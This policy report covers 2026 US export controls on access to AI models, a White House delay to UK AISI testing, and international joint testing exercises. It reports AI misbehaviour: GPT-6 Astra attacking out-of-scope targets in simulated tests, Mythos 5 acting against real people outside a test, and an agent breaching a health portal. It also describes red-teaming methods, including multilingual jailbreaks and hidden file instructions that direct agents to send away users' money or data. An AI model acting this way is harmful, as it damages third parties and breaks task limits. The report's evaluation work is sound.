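Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions that Lutnick relied on.

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
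- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, among them China and Russia.

The second provision concerns particular countries, but the order covered all foreign nationals. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis to the concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country. The government could reply that a Chinese or Russian service can open an account through a front company anywhere. That argument is fair for anonymous subscribers but much weaker for a known tester at an allied government's institute.

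Lawyers had more trouble with the idea that using a model is an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends it text and gets text back, while the weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to technology is not in itself a release of it. The Biden administration tried to control AI models in January 2025, but its rule covered only the weights, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled technology. BIS probably lacks that authority now, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass the bill.

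One argument for the government is that enough access to a model might amount to a transfer of the technology, because a user can distill the model by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to ordinary software. An engineer can, with much work, reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the regulations do not count giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a chatbot a controlled release.

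Rozenshtein also considers the argument that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working attack code might qualify. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not single out any kind of answer. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter was public, thought the government had a plausible legal framework but could justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was in dispute.

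### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes software for drafting and managing court cases, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order. The company was building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers who worked from Canada. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports the company's argument that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud. Legion also argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, and that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate statute on emergency economic powers protects from controls.

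Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Legion had asked the court to strike it down, so the withdrawal may have made the case moot, although a plaintiff can sometimes continue by showing that the government is likely to do the same thing again. No ruling or dismissal appears to have been reported since. As far as is publicly known, no court has decided whether access to a model is an export, and the government has not had to give up its claim that it is.

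### Effects on testers

The effect of such an order on testing depends on what the government treats as the export. Rozenshtein distinguishes between the weights, dangerous outputs and any use of the running model. The June order covered any use, but a later rule could be narrower. The table shows how each version would affect people without a licence.

| What needs a licence | Foreign institute testing over the internet | Foreign national at a US evaluator | Developer's foreign employee |
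|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No effect | No effect, unless the evaluator holds the weights | Cannot work directly with the weights |
| Dangerous outputs | Cannot draw out controlled information | Cannot draw out controlled information | Cannot draw out controlled information |
| Any use of the model | Cannot test | Cannot test | Cannot use the model |

An export control on dangerous outputs would hardly affect most customers, but for testers it could be nearly as bad as a full ban, because capability tests deliberately try to obtain such outputs. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that a pre-release test for cyber or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could release controlled information to whoever runs it. A foreign institute might therefore keep its access to a model but be unable to run the most important tests. The control could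 also restrict an American institute from sending its test transcripts to a foreign colleague.

Under the wording of the June order, AISI should have lost access to both models. It is a foreign body, and its San Francisco office would not have helped, because giving a British employee access there would be a deemed export to the UK. Anthropic also said it was removing access for all users, and the minister said that the models were unavailable worldwide and that the government was in touch with Washington. However, neither Anthropic in its statements nor the minister in the Lords specified whether AISI's own testing access had ended, and there is no public record of a licence for it. No other foreign institute appears to have reported losing access either.

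AISI had already finished its most important work when the order came, three days after the launch. The minister told the Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before release. If AISI did lose access, it could not do follow-up tests while Anthropic was replacing part of Fable's safeguards. Testers would want to attack a new safeguard, and Anthropic reports that CAISI did so but does not mention AISI. If Lutnick had sent the same letter a month earlier, AISI might not have been able to test the models before release at all.

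Third-party evaluators, the non-governmental organisations that test models independently, would have trouble complying with a nationality rule even if they were based in the United States, because they would have to know the immigration status of everyone with access to the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the duty can extend to contractors and affiliates, and to software that automatically passes requests to a controlled model. Much testing uses such software, and the whole team may read the answers. An evaluator could split its staff by nationality, but that might exclude the person who knows most about a particular threat. The exemption of 26 June covered the foreign employees of listed organisations. Published accounts of the list mention companies, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure,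 but no evaluators.

Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access and were not exempted until two weeks after the order. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. It would also affect testers, who depend on help from the developer's engineers. The idea of restricting foreign employees may outlast the order. Homeland Security News Wire cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American developers from frontier models, and that industry objections kept this out of an executive order of 2 June. The Homeland Security News Wire article recommends a published system for vetting individuals. A similar system could in principle clear a British or Japanese tester, though the article discusses only developers' staff.

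Allied governments disliked finding out how much they depended on Washington, and Semafor reported frustration among European officials. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The shutdown affected Americans as much as anyone, which supports his argument. The partial reopening supports it less, because American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 first, while allied governments did not know when they would.

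Since then, the government does not appear to have issued a general rule on access to models or an exemption for allied testers. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such measures, listed the June order as revoked and recorded no later step as of late November 2026. Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. In the meantime, he said, developers could follow the executive order's voluntary process, and they now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not.

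## The US-first review and the interruption of British testing

The US Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June 2026 and does not appear to have imposed any on another developer. But in September, for the first time, AISI did not test a new Anthropic model, and the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had examined them. Neither company had a legal duty to follow this request for a US-first review, but AISI had no legal right to the models, so the request was enough to interrupt its testing.

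### The executive order of 2 June

The idea that the American government should see new models before anyone else comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. He had nearly signed a very similar draft in late May. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had already invited AI executives when it cancelled the signing ceremony, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States, but both the draft and the final order rule that out.

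The order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the benchmark to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers who joined the framework could ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government.

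Earlier drafts had reportedly allowed 90 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* treats the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. It also notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing the partners.

The order does not mention foreign governments or their institutes. AISI would presumably count as one of the "other trusted partners", so it would get a model after the US government does, and American officials would have a say in whether it gets the model at all. If the US government takes its full 30 days, a foreign tester has ten days left with a model that is ready for testing 40 days before launch, and none with a model that is ready only 30 days before.

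The order also gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and only a consulting role to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. AISI had spent two years building a working relationship with CAISI, but other agencies were now responsible for most of the decisions.

### GPT-5.6, Gold Eagle and the word "voluntary"

The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) agrees that the order is "voluntary in form" but points to the mechanisms it creates, including the NSA's benchmark and the review before release.

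On 25 June, before that system was in place, OpenAI received a request from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the one that handles science and technology policy. They wanted its next model, GPT-5.6, to go only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, which relies on a single source, describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source quoted in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* said the government and OpenAI both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed to the limit, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

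According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, a press article that the University of Georgia reposted, OpenAI executives said the next day that the voluntary framework did not exist yet. The article concludes that working with the government on a launch "doesn't seem all that voluntary". Axios's source gave a milder account, saying that OpenAI had been cooperating since before the export-control order and that the government stepped in only because the model was so capable. But Altman had discussed GPT-5.6 with Howard Lutnick the day before the request became public. Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic less than two weeks earlier, and the controls on Fable 5 were still in force.

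In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the kind of clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order had called for. Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had each decided who could use their most capable hacking models, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme, Daybreak. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that both partner lists would now need explicit government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. One of the two people expected Gold Eagle to let the White House decide which companies could get new models.

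The White House gave a different account. According to The Next Web, it told CNBC that it does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* quotes an official saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

Both accounts could be literally true. The government might approve the names on a list without approving the release, and a company might remain legally free to ignore the government's wishes. What happens to a company that ignores them matters more, and there is only one known case. By Sacks's account, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5 in June, and Lutnick's letter followed. One case doesn't establish a policy, but any company's lawyers would consider it when the next request arrived.

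The agencies completed the framework in early August, roughly on time. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a voluntary scheme for testing models’ hacking abilities. It covers only closed models, and *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details. A foreign institute therefore could not look up how long it would have to wait or whom to ask.

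### How AISI lost access, and how it returned

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners in Project Glasswing. In its announcement, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

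The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI, although it had given similar American organisations access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

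AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter later in September that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. This meant that the company hadn't singled out AISI. De Zoete also stressed that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as saying that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", which doesn't necessarily mean all such models.

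On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met Trump in New York the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September, as Business Standard reported. In a public statement, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the story, and said that AISI "continues to work closely" with the US government and the companies.

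On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI early access. According to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), neither the White House nor the companies had responded to requests for comment. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced the next day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models.

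Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI regained access after 17 days, a figure others have also used. It counts the days between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days. Neither figure is the true length of the interruption, which is unknown because nobody has published the date of the request or the date AISI next received a model it had been waiting for.

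The June order was much easier to follow. It had a text, a scope, a withdrawal date and a stated legal basis, and Legion LegalTech could sue over it. In September there was no published document to challenge, and the White House could reverse its position without publicly acknowledging that it had held one. British ministers also had less reason to complain in public, because they wanted the access back and could still describe the relationship as close.

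### Which models AISI missed

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI is known to have missed.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None before launch; no public sign of access since |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly withheld until a US review; not officially confirmed |
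| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | AISI was testing it by 12 October; start date not public |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Before release, according to OpenAI |

The evidence is least clear on whether the request covered the three models of 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects Politico's report to them and counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic did not submit. Other accounts of the report mention only "new models". The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed any loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1. If the request covered these three, AISI probably missed the chance to test them before launch, since they were already out when the story broke.

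Narayan's announcement is limited evidence of a full recovery. He named only one model, Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had announced on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. The reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google may never have received one, in which case AISI could have been testing Argon even without a reversal. Narayan's announcement also came nearly two weeks after Google's, so it does not show whether AISI had the model before Google announced it.

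Better evidence came in December. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. OpenAI released the model about two weeks before AISI published its findings on 1 December, so AISI almost certainly got early access after the reversal.

There is no equivalent for Anthropic. In October, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published research on an Anthropic model in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), but the model was Mythos 5, which AISI had already been testing in July. AISI may well have received newer Anthropic models since, but neither it nor Anthropic appears to have said so.

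### Was it the policy for every new model?

The senior official who spoke to Politico presented the request as routine, saying that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Bloomberg called it a "change of US policy".

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra seems at first to contradict the official. The British government says that AISI tested Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release, which came within days of Mythos 5.1's. If the policy was to keep foreign testers away until launch, the US government did not apply it to Astra.

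But the official claimed only that the United States goes first. American agencies may have finished with Astra before AISI started, or at least seen enough of it to raise no objection. In that case, AISI's test would fit the policy. The dates on which each government received Astra would settle this, but they do not appear to be public.

The delay over Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain by a rule that the US government reviews models first. The June order gives the government 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. American organisations had Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so the review should have been over and AISI should have been next, but AISI still did not have the model weeks later. The delay makes more sense as a decision about who counts as a trusted partner, for which the order sets no criteria.

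The policy also cannot be very old. AISI tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release on 9 June, which was only a week after Trump signed the order and about two months before the agencies had a framework. "Every new frontier model" can therefore cover a few months of releases at most. Most likely, officials had been asking to see new models first since the summer, and in September they began to enforce the other part of the policy, that allies had to wait. If so, Bloomberg was right about the effect on Britain, and the official was partly right about the principle.

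### Security, protectionism or bargaining

The White House said it wanted to review the models and make sure American systems were secure before partners got access. A model that is very good at finding software flaws will find them in American hospitals and banks too, so there is some sense in fixing those flaws before more people can look for them. Recent incidents had made the danger more concrete. Australian officials disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. AISI had its own incident in July, when Mythos 5 took actions against real people outside a test. The AISI incident might have made officials more nervous about sharing models abroad, though no report makes that connection.

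Mint suggests that Washington may have been wary of letting foreign governments have powerful models before its own agencies had assessed them. That concern is fair even with a close ally, since AISI works with British intelligence and could learn of a weakness in an American system before its owner does. But Anthropic had given roughly 200 organisations access to its earlier Mythos model by June, and a secret is more likely to leak from 200 organisations than from AISI alone. The argument is weaker still for models already on general release. If anyone with an account could use Opus 5.5, withholding it from AISI protected American systems only if the concern was about the version with reduced safeguards.

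British officials first suspected protectionism. The June order promises an "America First cybersecurity effort", and American organisations did get a head start with Mythos 5.1. But protectionism usually means shielding domestic firms from foreign competitors, and AISI sells nothing. Its free tests help American companies repair their products. The officials had also blamed the companies, before Politico reported that the White House had made a request. According to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's article, the request forced the companies to choose between withholding models from AISI and displeasing the Trump administration. A company in that position may follow a protectionist policy without wanting one.

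Bargaining is the most speculative of the explanations. A quarrel between Burnham and Trump in New York cannot have started the interruption, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI three weeks before they met. The timing of later events gives the explanation some support. Burnham used his trip to the United Nations to promote AISI and called for a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". Politico's report appeared two days after the two men met, and the reversal followed in October after what Narayan described as conversations with the Americans.

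Nobody has reported that Britain gave anything in return for the reversal, and it does not seem to have given up its campaign for international rules. At the time of the reversal, Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the British government was preparing to call for international regulation. In late November, Burnham promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The reversal may have had more to do with a change of attitude in Washington, where a new government task force had announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents.

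On the available evidence, security best explains the US-first policy, but it does not explain why AISI was still waiting after American companies had Mythos 5.1. That delay can be explained without a hostile motive. American officials had to approve each new partner without published criteria or a deadline, and a foreign testing institute was probably not their most urgent case.

Problems at CAISI, the American testing institute, may have slowed the review. CAISI had lost staff and had no permanent director. It had dismissed one director within days of hiring them in April, and the next left after a few months, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report. The NSA has the main role in the new benchmark and far greater resources, so CAISI's troubles did not necessarily hold up the review. But a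 foreign tester that has to wait for American agencies to test first can be delayed by staff shortages at those agencies.

### What a delay costs a tester

AISI published its main findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico's report. The timing made the interruption somewhat less visible, because AISI was still producing results about a leading American model, using access it had received before the request became public.

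The findings concerned whether Astra stayed within the limits of its task. AISI tested a pre-release version in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, against targets outside the test's scope and without being asked to. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Under the same conditions, then, the newer model overstepped its instructions between four and five times as often. The public product has its filters on, so these rates should not be expected from it.

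An American review might not have produced this result. The June order calls for a benchmark of hacking capability, and a model that breaks into the wrong target still demonstrates that capability. Testers have to decide to check separately whether the model should have attacked that target. American agencies may have checked this too, but the benchmark is classified, and the order provides for sharing assessments only with developers and researchers "as appropriate". CAISI had stopped publishing its model assessments in June. Without AISI, the public might not have learned of the change.

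The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on AISI having had access to both models. A rate of 29.2% on its own would have been worrying but hard to interpret, since readers could not have known whether it was new. Missing a model leaves a gap in the record that remains after access returns. AISI had tested Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, but if it never receives Mythos 5.1, it will be unable to tell whether a change in the next version happened all at once or began in 5.1.

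A month's delay in testing looks small relative to the general pace of progress, and it doesn't make a model obsolete. AISI estimated in the spring that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, they grow by about 16% in 30 days and by about 21% in the 40 days between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal.

Losing a month of testing matters much more if it is the month before launch, when the developer can still act on a warning before the public is exposed. New models also arrive so quickly that a late test competes with the next one for AISI's limited number of engineers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google launched or announced at least six models in September alone. If three models reach AISI on the same day because a review has just ended, it must test some of them later or all of them less thoroughly.

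Late access can also leave a tester relying on tests that are too easy. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest hacking test, and expected it to last for some time. The first time AISI used the test, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help. GPT-6 Astra also solved it. An institute without access to the models would have continued to expect its hardest test to last for months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the network had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the result does not prove that either model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI still considered the result a conservative estimate of what the models can do.

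On 1 December, the day AISI published the result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to reassess their defences, disconnect systems that do not need the internet, and treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for about two weeks by then. If AISI had received the model only at launch and taken as long to test it, the advice would have come even later.

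## Joint testing exercises and the comparability of results

An institute's findings are easier to trust when a second institute has repeated the test and got the same result. Few foreign institutes get access to unreleased models, so few can repeat tests on them. Even with access, two competent teams can test the same model and get different scores. Since November 2024, a network of ten institutes and government offices has been trying to find out why, mostly using models that anyone can download.

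### The Network and its members

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) set out four areas of work: research, testing, shared ways of interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The members promised each other little, as their work "may include" joint tests and the sharing of domestic results "as appropriate".

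China is the most important country outside the Network because it has frontier developers. India is also outside, although it hosted the February 2026 AI summit, where the Network planned to meet. No Latin American country is a member, and Kenya is the only African one. These gaps affect the testing in small ways. In the 2025 exercises, for example, Australian researchers graded the Mandarin answers, Canada covered Telugu, and Singapore covered Hindi.

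In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator and helps to shape the members' work on measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, published in July 2026, lists the same ten members as before the name change.

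### Three exercises in nine months

The Network published the results of three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

| Exercise | Institutes | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages |
| Languages, February 2025 | Nine members, with American input on the hacking tests | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages; two hacking benchmarks |
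| Agents, July 2025 | Nine members, without the US | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking | 156 tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |

The pilot is the best evidence on how testers come to disagree, because the three teams published their separate scores for the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that the benchmarks (standard sets of questions) were probably too easy for Llama. This didn't matter much, since the teams wanted to study their own methods.

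On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the Americans recorded a score of 96.4% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's answers and the way the software extracted the final answer from the text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. Britain's score was 94.8%, so a small gap remained after the debugging.

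On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. The Singaporean team included four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The American team spent longer on its prompt, adding detailed instructions and a request to reason step by step, and the score rose to 82.7. The British and American teams reported margins of 0.4 and 0.3 points, but these cover only chance variation within one set-up, so a reader who saw only one of the two results would have had no reason to expect a nine-point gap.

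The American team also ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples in the prompts were in English, which may have widened the gap.

Singapore and Japan led the main part of the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards hold when users make harmful requests in languages other than English. The prompts asked for help with crimes, invasions of privacy and breaches of copyright, or tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, without identifying which model was which. Most languages scored slightly below English, but some differences were large. In Japan's tests, attempts to trick one of the models succeeded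 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. An institute that tested only in English would have badly overestimated how well that model protected Japanese users.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) also covers hacking tests. The British institute ran Mistral Large ten times on each task in Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and on a benchmark that France had built, for a total of about 130,800 samples. The members had agreed on the prompts beforehand, so they needed much less debugging than in the pilot.

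The third exercise tested models working as agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate sets of tests. Singapore ran the tests for fraud and data leaks, and the other institutes helped translate the tasks and grade the results. Some tasks asked the agent to do something criminal. Others were harmless requests, but the agent would come across a hidden instruction, for example in a file, to send the user's money or data to a stranger. On average, the larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23%.

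These pass rates reflect competence as well as safety. An agent could fail a harmless task because it was too cautious or because it was not capable enough, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution. An agent could also appear safe because it was incompetent. Canada's testers found that hidden instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, and concluded that the models were worse at following Farsi. The testers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

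For the hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models, which the report calls Model E and Model F, on Cybench and on an easier set of 79 tasks called Intercode. In one baseline, E succeeded in 67.5% of Intercode attempts and F in 56.5%, but on Cybench their success rates were 10.5% and 8.2%. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else the teams varied.

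There is no sign of a fourth exercise in 2026. The full reports on languages and agents came out in January 2026 but describe tests from 2025, and UK AISI's accounts of the Network's work in February and July 2026 cover only meetings and guidance. None of the three exercises involved an unreleased model or biological weapons. The British and American institutes had done such work together in late 2024, but under their own agreements with the developers. The Network has mostly tested models it can use without anyone's consent, so its exercises could continue if developers withdrew access, but they give little warning of risks from models that have not yet been released.

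### Why two institutes get different scores

The computing budget can affect results as much as the prompts affected the SQuAD scores, though this depends on the model. Testers usually limit an agent's budget in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Model E hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it solved almost nothing extra when the testers doubled the limit, because it had mostly been repeating itself without making progress. In AISI's test, by contrast, Mythos Preview was still improving when its budget ran out. Two institutes with different budgets might therefore agree about a weak model but disagree about a strong one, where the result matters more.

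Tools made less difference than one might expect. When testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents often ran Python from the command line instead. This used far more tokens, though, so a missing tool could lower the score considerably under a tight token limit.

When the testers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15, model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while model F's changed little. Seah and colleagues swap the two models in their list of key findings, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, repeats the error.

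Faults in the test environment can lower a score without anyone noticing. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of F's failed attempts and 13% of E's. In one task, the instructions gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. An institute that had corrected the file name would have recorded a higher score for the same model.

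Translation and local law can change what a prompt tests. One English prompt in the second exercise asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds innocent. Another prompt was meant to test respect for copyright, but it used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Testing agents is harder because testers also have to translate parts of the software. If they translate a person's name in the task but not in the tool that looks it up, the agent fails regardless of its ability.

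The institutes used other language models to grade the answers, because people cannot easily read thousands of answers in ten languages. These automated graders were usually too lenient when they made errors. In one set of Japanese tests, human reviewers judged 111 of 800 answers unacceptable, and the automated grader accepted 59 of those 111. It never rejected an answer that the reviewers had accepted. Across all the languages, the answers that graders most often wrongly accepted were those that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help. In the agents exercise, the two graders disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on average, again usually because they were too lenient. If one institute uses an automated grader and another uses people to test the same model, the first will probably report that the model is safer.

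Human graders also vary in their judgments. French and English reviewers in the second exercise reached different verdicts on very similar answers about disabling copyright protection. Japan's team noted that reviewers could see the model's name and the automated verdict, which may have swayed them. The third exercise kept the automated verdicts apart from the main grading sheet. Even so, the Canadian and French chapters of the same report give different pass rates for the larger model in English, 57.1% and 60% respectively, without explaining the difference. The two teams may have treated ungradable tasks differently.

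Finally, the institutes may not be testing the same model. Companies that host open-weight models sometimes compress them to save memory, which can change the answers, so Japan and Australia repeated some tests on other systems to check for this. With open weights, testers can at least agree to use the same file, but the developer of a closed model can change it, or the filters around it, between one institute's test and the next.

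### A worked example: three successes and six

Two institutes could run the same task on the same model ten times each, and one could see three successes and the other six. AISI got those same counts from two versions of Mythos Preview. Models often solve a task on some attempts and fail it on others. In the 2025 hacking tests, this happened on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks for Model F and on 39 for Model E.

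The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate. For a share of successes p in n attempts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For three successes in ten, this gives 35.6% ± 24.8 points, or about 11% to 60%. For six in ten, it gives about 31% to 83%. The exact method usually gives a slightly wider range. Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap heavily, as these do, so it is better to compare the results directly. If chance alone had divided the nine successes in the twenty runs between the institutes, a gap of three or more would arise about 37% of the time. The results are therefore no evidence of a real difference, though they don't rule out a large one. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, each institute would need about 42 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

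Pooling the runs gives a better estimate. If both institutes used the same model version, prompt, tools and budget, they can combine their results into nine successes in twenty runs, or 45%, with an interval of about 26% to 66%. If all ten members of the Network ran the task ten times each and saw 45 successes, the interval would shrink to about 36% to 55%. But repeating one task only measures performance on that task. In the 2025 hacking tests, going from five attempts per task to ten hardly reduced the uncertainty in the overall score, so at that point the institutes would probably gain more by dividing up a larger set of tasks.

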